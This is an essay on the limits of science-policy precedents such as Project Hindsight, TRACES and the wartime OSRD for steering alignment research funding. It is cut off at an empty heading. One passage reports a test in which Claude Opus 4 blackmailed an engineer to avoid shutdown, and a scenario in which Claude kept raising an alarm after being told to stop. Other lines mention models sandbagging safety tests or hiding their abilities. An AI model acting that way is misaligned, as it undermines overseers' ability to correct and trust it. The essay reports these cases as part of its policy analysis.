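# Limits of science-policy precedents for steering alignment research

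## What the argument from science policy says, and how it can fail

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests for unwanted behaviour, attempts to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, and some theory. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of this work. Non-profit groups, universities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also do it. Philanthropic foundations, governments and the companies themselves fund it. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), these funders apply no common check on how far a project also makes AI systems more powerful.

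People who argue about how to spend money on alignment research often borrow lessons from older disputes over medical and military research, especially over whether to let scientists choose their own problems or direct them toward a goal. A past episode used this way is a precedent, and a lesson that is true of the precedent may still be wrong for alignment.

### Why people dispute the steering of alignment research

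Steering means using money, access or instructions to change which questions researchers work on. It would cause less trouble if everyone in the field wanted the same thing. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three ideals that share the name: task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance (roughly, doing the job properly, showing good judgement among people, and not seizing control from them). Progress on one might set back another. A model with a better grasp of its own situation may make fewer incompetent mistakes but may also be better at deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The paper poses this trade-off as a question for experiment and offers no data on it, but if the trade-off is real, a funder who backs "alignment" is already favouring some of these ideals over others.

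The most common fear is that funders and researchers will drift away from deeper questions and towards policy-legible results, which a policymaker can grasp and use without technical training. In a well-known example from May 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid a shutdown, threatening to reveal private information such as an engineer's affair (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*). A member of the company's alignment-science team later told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) noted that researchers construct such scenes on purpose, which raises the question of what they prove and whose interests they serve. Its report concerned a later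 Anthropic scenario, in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a simulated version of the chief executive had told it to stop. The lead researcher answered that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

Wei Dai (2025) states this fear most sharply in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved, and illegible if they may overlook it and deploy the system anyway. Dai argues that solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so such work has low or even negative value. Researchers and funders will probably miss the illegible problems too, which leaves them neglected.

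Solving a legible problem can have negative value only if leaders would otherwise wait for the solution before deploying. If a company would deploy anyway, solving the problem does not bring the date forward, and the work is useful. Dai also records a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that solving a legible problem, such as aligning current models, may be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one, such as aligning far stronger models. One commenter on the post distrusted this kind of reasoning because it counts good work as bad because of how other people might respond to it.

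Dai holds that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. By that standard the blackmail test was very valuable, because it showed a risk to people who had never thought about it. So policy-legible work does not necessarily hinder deeper work. Funders should worry about what happens to questions that will not produce a vivid scene or a test score, however long someone works on them.

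It is hard to say whether the drift has happened. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) sorted publications by keyword and put 82.9% of 2025's alignment papers in a single approach, which trains a model to raise one overall score. The four approaches it tracks had roughly equal shares in 2022. These figures depend a good deal on the choice of keywords, and they measure crowding without identifying its cause. The paper links the shift to the spread of training on human feedback and doesn't mention policymakers in that explanation. The habits of AI research in general may explain the shift just as well. Mainstream work rewards average performance on benchmarks (standard tests), whereas alignment research, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), has to establish safety in the worst case, which can be dreadful even when the average is excellent.

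Automation could strengthen the pull towards whatever researchers can score. AI systems can now do some alignment work, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only ten failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. If they don't, automation will make work on the measurable part of the field easier without doing the same for the rest. All this makes the fear plausible but doesn't show how large the effect would be. Because there is so little direct evidence about alignment, it is natural to look at what happened when other sciences were steered.

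### Bush, Kilgore and Stokes

People who argue for scientists' freedom to choose their research most often cite *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945). Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run the US government's wartime research agency, addressed it to the president in July 1945. "Basic research is performed without thought of practical ends," he wrote, but he argued that it supplies the knowledge from which practical applications come. His reasoning was partly statistical. Nobody can predict what a particular investigation will yield, but some fraction of investigations is certain to yield something highly useful, often in a field remote from the one where it started. He concluded that a government should fund a broad range of research and let scientists choose their own subjects. Here, "undirected research" means research whose questions scientists choose for the sake of understanding,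 with no application set by the funder. Other writers call it basic or non-mission research.

Bush wanted some research to be directed, which those who quote him against all steering leave out. He called for more military research in peacetime, and he thought government coordination was very effective at turning a newly discovered drug into a treatment doctors could use.

His opponent was Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia who introduced bills for a different kind of agency from 1942. Laird (2020) recounts in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems* that Kilgore wanted to direct research to national needs and give a range of constituencies, not only scientists, a say in which projects got money. This is a case for mission-oriented research, which a funder supports in order to reach a stated practical goal, whether the methods are basic or applied. Mills (2021) sums up Bush's rival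 system as "support without control" in *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past*.

Neither man got his way. The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, paid for basic research in universities, as Bush had proposed, under a director appointed by the president, as Kilgore had proposed. But the defence, atomic energy, space and health agencies came to dominate federal research. Laird describes the result as a hybrid, in which some agencies took up Bush's ideas and others kept to older, mission-oriented ways of funding. Post-war American science flourished under both systems at once, so anyone who uses it as a precedent cannot treat its success as a clean test of either.

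The quarrel has continued inside the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, where many biomedical scientists favour basic work and lobbies for particular diseases favour targeted work. Views on steering often follow interests. The industries that use the results, for example, have tended to side with the scientists, partly because targeted public programmes might produce cures that compete with their products.

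Bush's allies defended undirected research with what people now call the linear model: basic research leads to applied research, which leads to development and then to products. Bush himself, by Laird's account, knew that this was far too simple and found it politically useful. The political scientist Donald Stokes attacked its starting point. In Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, the objection is that a single line from basic to applied has no place for Louis Pasteur, who studied microorganisms at the most fundamental level because he wanted to deal with spoiled milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions. Does the research seek fundamental understanding? Do considerations of use inspire it? Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom gets a yes and a no. Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting gets a no and a yes.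 Pasteur gets two yeses, and Stokes called work like his use-inspired basic research. (Some research gets two noes. Stokes left that quadrant without a name but insisted that it is not empty.)

Alignment research aims at a use almost by definition, so little of it belongs in Bohr's quadrant, and the choice is mostly between Pasteur's kind of work and Edison's. Another of Stokes's examples, Irving Langmuir, is an even closer parallel. He won a Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of surfaces that nobody had seen until General Electric manufactured them, and alignment researchers likewise study behaviour that exists only in manufactured systems. But the quadrants classify research by its purpose, while steering concerns who chooses the question. A foundation can get use-inspired basic research either by ordering it or by giving complete freedom to a researcher who cares about it, so a defence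 of Pasteur's kind of work is not in itself an argument for or against steering.

### The form of the argument

Stripped down, an argument from precedent looks like this:

1. In case P, steering of kind S had effect E.
2. Alignment research resembles P.
3. So S will have effect E in alignment research.

The argument can fail at its first line, before it reaches alignment. The favourite P is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, with the Apollo programme to land people on the moon close behind. In *The Science Before the War*, Mills says many people conclude from such cases that great technological feats need a government to direct research at practical goals and waste nothing on curiosity. He calls this flawed historical reasoning, because the bomb, radar and the computer all drew on discoveries that came mostly from undirected research, years or decades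 before the war. He also quotes an opponent, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University, who called Bush's claim for curiosity a "bald-faced but beautiful lie". Mills does not deny that a large government effort produced the bomb. His evidence is against the idea that direction was enough on its own, but direction may still work well once the underlying science exists.

Most of the disagreement about alignment is over the second line. "Resembles" is vague, and any two research programmes differ in many ways. A difference between the precedent and the present case (a disanalogy) weakens the argument only if E depended on the feature that differs.

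Suppose someone cites the Manhattan Project to show that a government can get a new energy technology built and in use within a few years if it pays for the research and directs it. One critic objects that the bomb came out of nuclear physics, whereas solar panels come out of materials science. This difference doesn't weaken the argument unless the critic gives a reason to think the effect depended on the branch of science. Another critic makes a stronger objection: the government was the bomb's only user and had already decided to use it, whereas millions of households and firms must each decide to buy a solar panel. This weakens the case that a government can get the technology into use, but the precedent may still show that a directed programme can get it built.

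Bush reasoned similarly about his own agency. He thought many wartime lessons would be useful in peace, but he urged caution in applying wartime methods to "the very different conditions of peace" and wanted the rigid controls removed.

### A model test: Manhattan, Apollo and climate change

In *Public R&D and social challenges*, the economists Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) applied this kind of test to calls for a new Manhattan or Apollo project against climate change, and thought these were the wrong models. Each project aimed at one technological capability and ended once it was achieved, whereas addressing climate change requires many technologies and long-term support. The agency that funded the research also used the results, but private firms and others who may have funded none of the research will decide whether to adopt a clean technology. New energy technologies must also compete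 with existing ones that have powerful economic interests behind them. Finally, the federal government funded all of Manhattan and Apollo, while clean energy will also need private investment.

Each item on that list connects to something the old projects achieved. A single objective let managers know what to build and when to stop. An agency that was its own customer and had no established rival to displace did not have to persuade anyone to adopt the result, and one that supplied all the money did not have to persuade investors. Without these features, there is no longer reason to expect the same success, though Foray and colleagues argue from the structure of the cases and do not try to measure how much each feature contributed. They do not reject mission-oriented research, but want programmes that fit the problem, with stable funding and room for competing approaches.

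Alignment gives a mixed result on the same list. It has no single technical objective and no clear point at which the work is finished, although parts of the field, such as the ten measurable failures, have targets clear enough to suit a Manhattan-style project. Funding is mixed, as in energy. New methods have to displace training methods that companies have already built products on, and a method that makes a model safer but less capable starts at a disadvantage. Who can use the results depends on who funds the research. A company that pays its own researchers can put their method into its next model, which is closer to the bomb than anything in climate policy is. A foundation or a ministry needs a company to adopt the method it paid for. A government-run "Manhattan Project for alignment" might well produce a good technique but have no means of getting it used unless the government also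 regulated the companies or bought from them.

Foray and colleagues warn that when established firms or user groups dominate the agenda of a public programme, it tends to settle for near-term improvements to existing technology. They cite American agricultural research as an example of how powerful users can capture a programme. Their warning is about public money, but a company that funds alignment research, uses the results and sells the product has at least as much reason to prefer the near-term fix.

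That list came from climate change, and alignment may differ from the usual precedents in four ways that three economists in 2012 had no reason to consider. First, some timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) are so short that slow research might arrive too late to matter. Second, a few funders may pay for so much of the work outside companies that most of their grantees could not replace them. Third, many experiments need frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the companies that trained these models usually own them and decide who may study them. Fourth, alignment may be pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share a definition of the problem, methods or standards of success, so a funder who sets them a target may be guessing at the right one.

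## How long research takes to pay off: Project Hindsight and TRACES

Anyone who says that timelines are too short for slow research is comparing the time until AI reaches some level of capability with the lag between a piece of research and the practical result that uses it. In the 1960s, two parts of the US government tried to measure this lag by working backwards from finished inventions, and they came to nearly opposite conclusions about which kind of research matters.

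### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department conducted the first of the two studies to find out what its spending on science and technology had contributed to its weapons. It estimated that it had spent about $10 billion between 1945 and 1963, and it faced suggestions that it could cut this budget and rely on research that civilian agencies such as NASA already funded. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gives the full results and follows an interim report from 1966.

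Teams of experienced scientists and engineers studied 20 recent weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. For each one, they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the engineers who had used a new idea where it came from, then traced it back through people and documents to whoever had thought of it first. They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first examined or tested it. Each team had about three months. Together they documented 710 events, which they guessed was a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

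Project Hindsight classed 91% of the 710 events as technology, such as a new material or the first demonstration that a device could do some job. The other 9% were science, meaning theory, mathematics or experiments on natural phenomena. Even there, nearly all the researchers were trying to help with a practical problem. Only two events, or 0.3% of the total, came from undirected research.

The funding figures support the same conclusion. About 95% of the useful knowledge came from work that the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly. Industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion on science and technology over the same years, so their share would have been roughly 40% if useful knowledge were proportional to spending. People who study a user's problems at the user's expense apparently produce more of what that user needs. But weapons engineers would also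 tend to draw on research they already knew about, and the department had paid for most of that.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that basic research on an assigned problem was used in a weapon about nine years after it was conceived. Some events from undirected research took 20 years or more.

The project's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, warned against treating these findings as a case for cancelling undirected research. He thought it unlikely that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier, and who knew no wave mechanics, could have invented the transistor. He also thought that undirected research contributed in ways his method could not trace, because engineers learn the laws of Newton and Maxwell as students and look up later results in handbooks, and nobody would list either as the source of an idea. The warning did little to calm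 the dispute. The National Science Foundation, which funded much of the country's undirected research, had objected to a draft of the interim report, and the department had softened the passage on such research before releasing it. The foundation then commissioned its own study.

### TRACES and the biomedical count

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic compounds used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them). Researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago charted the main events behind each innovation and sorted them into non-mission (in effect, undirected) research, mission-oriented research, and development.

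TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and classed about 70% of the events as non-mission research. These events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The chart for ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and includes telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Some of the steps are many years apart, and events are most frequent in the 1930s. The chart ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first had a commercial use for the material. The National Science Foundation concluded that in all five cases, non-mission research provided the origins from which the innovation could develop.

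A few years later, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) did a similar count for medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*. They identified 529 key articles on which ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease, including open-heart surgery, had depended. They judged that 41% of the articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time. This result is much closer to that of TRACES than to that of Hindsight, but most of the articles still reported work aimed at a medical problem.

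So the share of useful research that was undirected is 0.3%, 41% or 70%, depending on whom one asks.

### Why the answers differ

A good deal of the gap comes from the rules for counting. Hindsight's teams counted only what distinguished a new weapon from its predecessor and left out anything both relied on. They did not count the discovery of radio waves toward a new radar, for example, because the old radar had used them too. If the predecessor had used a cruder version of some technology, they traced that technology back only to the predecessor's development, which was usually after 1945. They went back further for science, accepting some events from as early as 1935.

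Investigators who look back only 20 or 30 years also can't find a lag of 50, so their own rules cut short the figure of "20 years or more." Science clearly mattered to these weapons, but much of it was a hundred years old, which hints at how much the rules cut off. Fewer than 16% of the technological events rested on science done after 1935. The rest came straight from nineteenth-century theory, from trial and error, or from inventions that needed no scientific explanation.

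One defence of the short window is that, in the charts for individual weapons, events become rarer as one goes back beyond about five years before development began. If the window had cut off a large body of earlier work, one would expect events to stay frequent up to its edge. But the subtraction rule also removes early events, and engineers remember the distant past less well than the recent past, so this evidence is weaker than it would otherwise be. It still gives some support to the narrower claim that people improving an existing type of machine draw mostly on recent engineering.

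Minuteman II, one of Hindsight's cases, was an improved Minuteman I, and the improvement took about 50 advances, nearly all of them in engineering. The pill and the video recorder, which TRACES covers, were new kinds of thing, so it is not surprising that they were closer to basic science. TRACES covers only five innovations, and a different five might have given quite a different percentage. It also ends at the point of innovation, while Hindsight's teams kept counting after engineers had begun to develop a weapon. In Hindsight, 41% of the events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind Minuteman II happened after development had started. If TRACES had followed the video recorder through its first decade on the market, it would surely have recorded more mission-oriented work.

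Some of the difference is just labelling. Hindsight's teams classed the development of a new material as technology. A TRACES researcher could class the same work as non-mission research if the chemist had no particular product in mind, and each of the five TRACES teams did its own sorting, with less detailed rules. Neither study's findings embarrassed its sponsor, either. Hindsight's sponsor wanted efficient weapons programmes, and the sponsor of TRACES had a budget for undirected research to defend.

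Hindsight's teams counted every event equally, so the transistor counted for as much as a better way of welding aluminium. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this choice by arguing that the transistor would be little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. The missile misses unless every part works, it reasoned, so the parts are equally valuable.

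This argument is sound for missiles but a poor guide to funding, because it shows that each advance was necessary without showing how hard each would have been to replace. Engineers who need a better capacitor can usually try several known ways to make one. By Isenson's own account, people who knew no wave mechanics had no such route to the transistor. The transistor also went into many systems, and in his report Isenson names it, with information theory, inertial guidance and rocket propulsion, as one of four groups of scientific work on which an unusual number of weapons relied.

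Most of the research behind those four groups was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems design engineers had. In Stokes's terms, it belonged in Pasteur's quadrant, which is use-inspired basic research. Hindsight's findings support funding such research, although the 0.3% figure alone may suggest otherwise.

If alignment needs a long series of improvements to existing training methods, it resembles Minuteman II, and Hindsight's nine-year lag and engineering-heavy mix of work are probably the better guide. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, TRACES is closer. The Virus Cancer Program is the more relevant precedent for whether the field has any basic science to draw on.

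### Reading the TRACES curve as a funder

The TRACES researchers plotted how much non-mission and mission-oriented research was complete at different times before an innovation. Of the non-mission events, 30% had happened by 30 years before the innovation, 70% by 20 years before and 85% by 10 years before. For mission-oriented research, the figures were 22%, 38% and 62%.

Subtracting these percentages from 100 shows that 15% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented events were still to come ten years before the innovation. Shares for other horizons have to be estimated, most simply by assuming that events are spread evenly between the known points.

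| Years left before the innovation | Non-mission events still to come | Mission-oriented events still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 5% | about 11% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 25 | about 50% | about 70% |

A funder with 25 years can reasonably pay for both undirected and mission-oriented research, because half of the undirected research that ends up mattering is still to be done and the advantage of mission-oriented work is modest. With 10 years, much more of the undirected research has already been done, so the funder would do better to look for uses of what scientists already know. With three years, little research of either kind remains, and most of the remaining work is presumably development. The ratio between the two columns rises from 1.4 at 25 years to about 2.5 at three, which is roughly how much the case for undirected research weakens relative to mission-oriented research.

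However, each column is a share of its own kind of research, and there was far more of one kind than of the other. Take 100 TRACES events. About 70 are non-mission and at most 30 are mission-oriented, since development has to fit into the remainder too. In the last ten years before the innovation, then, there were 10 or 11 non-mission events (15% of 70) and no more than 11 mission-oriented ones (38% of 30). So even in the final decade the innovation drew on about as much undirected research as mission-oriented research. Someone could cite the same curve to show that late undirected work is nearly useless or that it is indispensable, and both would have the arithmetic right. (The second conclusion leans on the 70%, which generous sorting may have inflated.)

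A more basic problem with relying on the curve is that a funder never knows how far away the innovation is. The researchers who drew the curve knew the date of each innovation and measured back from it. In 1930 nobody working on ferrites could have said that there were two decades to go, because nobody was waiting for a computer memory. A funder who takes "three years left" from an AI forecast and looks up three years in the table is assuming that a solution to alignment will arrive exactly when it is needed. If the necessary conceptual work hasn't happened yet, the more natural conclusion is that the solution is more than three years away and the deadline may pass first.

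The curve also covers only successes. Everyone who drew these charts began with something that worked and traced the research behind it, so research that led nowhere never appears. Suppose that scientists carried out 1,000 undirected projects and 100 mission-oriented ones, and that an innovation drew on seven of the first and three of the second. The chart would show 70% undirected research, just as TRACES does. Yet a mission-oriented project would have been more than four times as likely to contribute (3% against 0.7%). With different numbers of failures, the same chart could appear even if undirected projects were the more likely to contribute. Bush may well be right that some fraction of undirected investigations is bound to yield something useful, but a funder needs to know the fraction, which these studies could not have measured. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering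 acknowledged that studying only research that someone had used risked serious errors of omission.

Finally, a chart that ends in the 1950s or 1960s leaves out every later use of the same research. Research published in 1940 may have contributed to one innovation in 1955 and a more important one in 1995. The average time from a piece of research to its uses can therefore be much longer than the average time from an innovation back to the research behind it. A funder deciding whether to pay for research would want to know the first figure.

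The two studies still support a fairly weak but useful conclusion. In both, undirected research tended to come early, often decades before it was used. None of the evidence suggests that undirected research commissioned late will usually produce results in time.

### How much time there is

The lag before research pays off would hardly matter if AI were a century away from being able to do serious damage. Forecasts published in 2026 disagree by more than two decades about when that could happen.

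In late July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The first date is less than two years away and the second is six. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace held for three years, the length would double eight or nine times, and a system that could do one day's work at the start could do a project of one to two working years at the end. Three years is a long way to extend a trend that has been this fast for only a short time.

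The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the medians would be later.

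People disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A system could fall well short of that and still be able to deceive its overseers or break into a power company. Alignment research has to produce its results before somebody deploys a system that would be dangerous without them, and nobody publishes a forecast of that date. It could come years before the institute's date. Governments or companies could also delay it by deliberately slowing development.

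The panel may expect progress to be too slow, even on its own definition. The institute has written elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Metaculus forecasts may err in the opposite direction, because people who choose to forecast AI there may already expect a lot from it. Neither group has a record of being right about general AI, since it can happen at most once.

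The size of the disanalogy depends on which date is used. On the TRACES curve, about 9% of the non-mission events and 23% of the mission-oriented ones would still lie ahead with six years left, as the Metaculus date implies. With 24 years left, as the expert panel's date of 2050 implies, the figures are 46% and 68%. Someone who accepts the Metaculus date therefore has good reason to say that the post-war case for undirected research doesn't carry over to alignment, because that case assumed there would be decades to put discoveries to use. Someone who accepts the expert panel's date has almost as much time as the scientists in TRACES had, so this objection does little to weaken the precedent. The two could therefore disagree about what to fund even if they agreed completely about the history of science.

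Most funders are unsure of the date, and they don't have to pick one. If a funder gives equal weight to six years and 24 years, more than four-fifths of the potential gain from non-mission research comes from the long case (46 points out of 55). For mission-oriented research, the share is about three-quarters. This uncertainty is a reason to keep some money in slow research and to judge that research by whether it would be useful in the 2040s, since requiring it to produce results by 2030 as well will only make it a worse version of fast research. A funder might object that in the long case others will have time to fund slow research later, whereas in the short case the only chance is now. That seems right, but research with a 20-year lag that starts in 2032 will not be ready until 2052.

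### Will AI researchers shorten the lag?

The main reply is that the past lags occurred when humans did the research. If AI systems take over much of it, twenty years of work might take two, and conceptual work done today could still prove useful before the deadline.

If the deadline is the Metaculus date, six years away, and AI systems begin to speed up alignment research in two years, research that starts now would have four years to benefit from the speed-up. Directed basic research, with Hindsight's nine-year lag, would still have seven years of work left, so it would have to go 1.75 times as fast as it does now. Undirected research, with a 20-year lag, would have 18 years left and would have to go 4.5 times as fast. With a deadline in 2050, neither would need to speed up. A speed-up of 1.75 times doesn't sound far-fetched, but 4.5 times is a lot to count on. The same automation would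 also speed up work on making AI more capable. A forecaster who expects this has already moved the deadline forward to allow for it, but one who hasn't would need to do so before crediting alignment research with the speed-up.

However, the lag includes waiting as well as work. Much of the time between crystal chemistry in 1895 and computer memory in the 1950s passed without work on ferrites. The knowledge sat in journals until someone needed it, and faster researchers would not have made the need arise sooner. This favours early conceptual work on alignment, because its users already exist, know roughly what they want, and can adopt a new training method without building a factory. Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017, and by early 2022 OpenAI was using a version of the method in models it sold to customers, a lag of about five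 years with hardly any help from AI. This is a single example, picked because it succeeded, so it is open to the same complaint as the TRACES charts. Still, alignment research is mostly use-inspired, and for such work nine years is a better starting guess than 20.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives grounds for optimism about using AI systems on problems that someone has already clearly defined. The ten failures in the paper were measurable, so the systems could try something, check the score and try again.

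Kirgis and colleagues directly tested AI agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result, so the problem was probably not specific to one company's model.

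Two papers is a very small sample, and scientists may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. The models are also improving so quickly that a result from July may not describe next summer's systems. Still, the pattern fits the other paper. The agents could carry out the steps of a research project, but they fell short when they had to start from an open question and produce something a knowledgeable researcher would accept.

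If that remains true for a few years, the reply to short timelines works for only some early conceptual research. It works best for research that turns a vague worry into a testable problem. For example, once someone has worked out what it would mean for a model to hide its abilities and how to catch it doing so, automated researchers can try fixes much faster than people can. Similarly, more than 85% of the technological events in Hindsight came after a group concerned with the application had defined the problem. Automation seems most likely to shorten the lag after that point. Conceptual work that needs another decade of human thought before it yields a testable question gains much less, because AI systems have so far done that kind of thinking badly.

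They may soon do that part well too. An AI system might then be able to redo a human theorist's 2026 work in a week in 2030, and funding that work early would have had little point. But someone would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. If an automated researcher proposes a new account of what makes a model trustworthy, its developers can't check the account against a benchmark, because the choice of benchmark depends on which account is right. They also can't simply ask the system, because its own trustworthiness is part of what they want to establish. They'll need people who have already thought hard about the question, and who take years to train. Isenson made much the same point about weapons when he argued that one of the main returns on undirected research was the education of the engineers who later used it.

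## Research under wartime urgency: the Office of Scientific Research and Development

The United States fought in the Second World War for less than four years, under half the nine-year lag that Project Hindsight found for directed basic research. In that time, scientists turned radar, penicillin and nuclear fission into things the armed forces could use. Short timelines distinguish alignment from the peacetime disputes over who should choose scientists' problems, but scientists have worked to a deadline before, so urgency alone doesn't rule out every precedent from science policy.

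Bush's wartime agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), organised most of this work. Bush persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create its forerunner in June 1940, eighteen months before Pearl Harbor. OSRD absorbed the forerunner a year later, added medical research, and closed in 1947. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, point out that OSRD started the fission research behind the Manhattan Project alongside dozens of other programmes. They also warn that much of what we know about OSRD comes from the people who ran it, who had policies of their own to promote.

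### How the agency worked

OSRD contracted out its research. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, mostly firms and universities. Spending totaled about $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars), and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23% of it. Before the war, the federal government had funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture.

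Civilian scientists and military officers chose the problems together. Ideas could come from OSRD's own sections, the armed services or an ally. For weapons and equipment, a section turned the idea into a plan, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. His first condition was that a project should help win the current war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in a later war.

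Researchers had considerable freedom once they had agreed on a problem. A typical contract stated the objective in general terms, set a date for the final report and left the method to the contractor. It ran for perhaps six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Many contractors started work with only a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Bush called this freedom "giving a man his head" and considered it compatible with agreeing on the man's objectives in advance.

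OSRD kept tight control over which problems researchers worked on but gave them considerable freedom in how to solve them. The long-running debate over freedom and direction in science tends to treat the choice of problem and the choice of method as one decision. An alignment funder could divide control as OSRD did, whether or not it supports crash programmes.

After the research was finished, OSRD also found manufacturers, arranged trial production and sent scientists to the front to show soldiers how to use the equipment. When nobody knew which method would work, it often paid for several at once.

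### Fission

Physicists had split the uranium nucleus before OSRD existed and realised that one fission might set off others in a chain reaction. They did not know whether anyone could use this to make a bomb. The first contracts, in the autumn of 1940, paid for measurements of the fundamental constants of fission. Bush's colleagues disagreed about whether a country preparing for war should spend money on this work, so they asked a group of physicists not deeply involved in it for a review. The reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but admitted that useful results would probably take years. Even then the programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

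In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead on a larger scale, although Bush could show him only laboratory data. By May 1942 there were five candidate methods for producing bomb material. Three separated the useful isotope of uranium from the rest, and two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. Nobody could tell which was best, so the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that any of them worked. In December a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. OSRD had given up on the centrifuge method by the spring of 1943, and it dropped one of the reactor designs soon afterwards. On 1 May it transferred its fission research to the Army, which ran the Manhattan Project and concentrated on engineering and production.

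The Army did not need persuading to use the bomb, and nobody who watched the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 could doubt that it worked.

OSRD's fission contracts were worth $19 million. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $2 billion. So the research that showed which methods were viable cost about 1% as much as the project that followed.

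### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. In 1939, a laboratory at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the substance responsible. They couldn't make enough of it to test in people, and British companies were too stretched by the war to help. Florey went to America in 1941 to find someone who could produce enough.

OSRD's medical committee supported two approaches to producing penicillin. One was to grow the mould in bulk and extract the drug. The other was to work out the structure of the molecule and synthesize it, which the committee thought was the surer way to large quantities.

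Growing the mould was mainly a production problem. A Department of Agriculture laboratory improved the fermentation, and four drug companies (Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle) funded their own work on manufacturing. The committee mostly persuaded the companies to take part and passed information between them. Merck worried that sharing information would break antitrust law, so the government arranged permission. Bush still complained that the companies had cooperated only "after a fashion", and the official who ran the later production programme thought freer exchange would have sped up progress.

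Doctors could tell whether penicillin worked by watching whether infected patients recovered, and they sent in reports on more than 10,000 patients. The armed forces wanted as much of the drug as they could get. In the spring of 1942, the United States had enough to treat one patient. By June 1945, manufacturers were making nearly 650 billion units a month, enough to treat about 650,000 patients at about a million units per patient.

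The effort to synthesise penicillin failed. Some of the chemists had promised results within months, but the molecule was much harder to make than they expected, and the committee closed the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful. The research helped chemists make valuable new penicillins in the 1950s, but it may have done some harm during the war, because companies reportedly hesitated to build fermentation plants that a cheap synthetic version could make worthless. If the committee had funded only synthesis, its favourite approach, the troops would have had no penicillin.

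### Radar, malaria and vaccines

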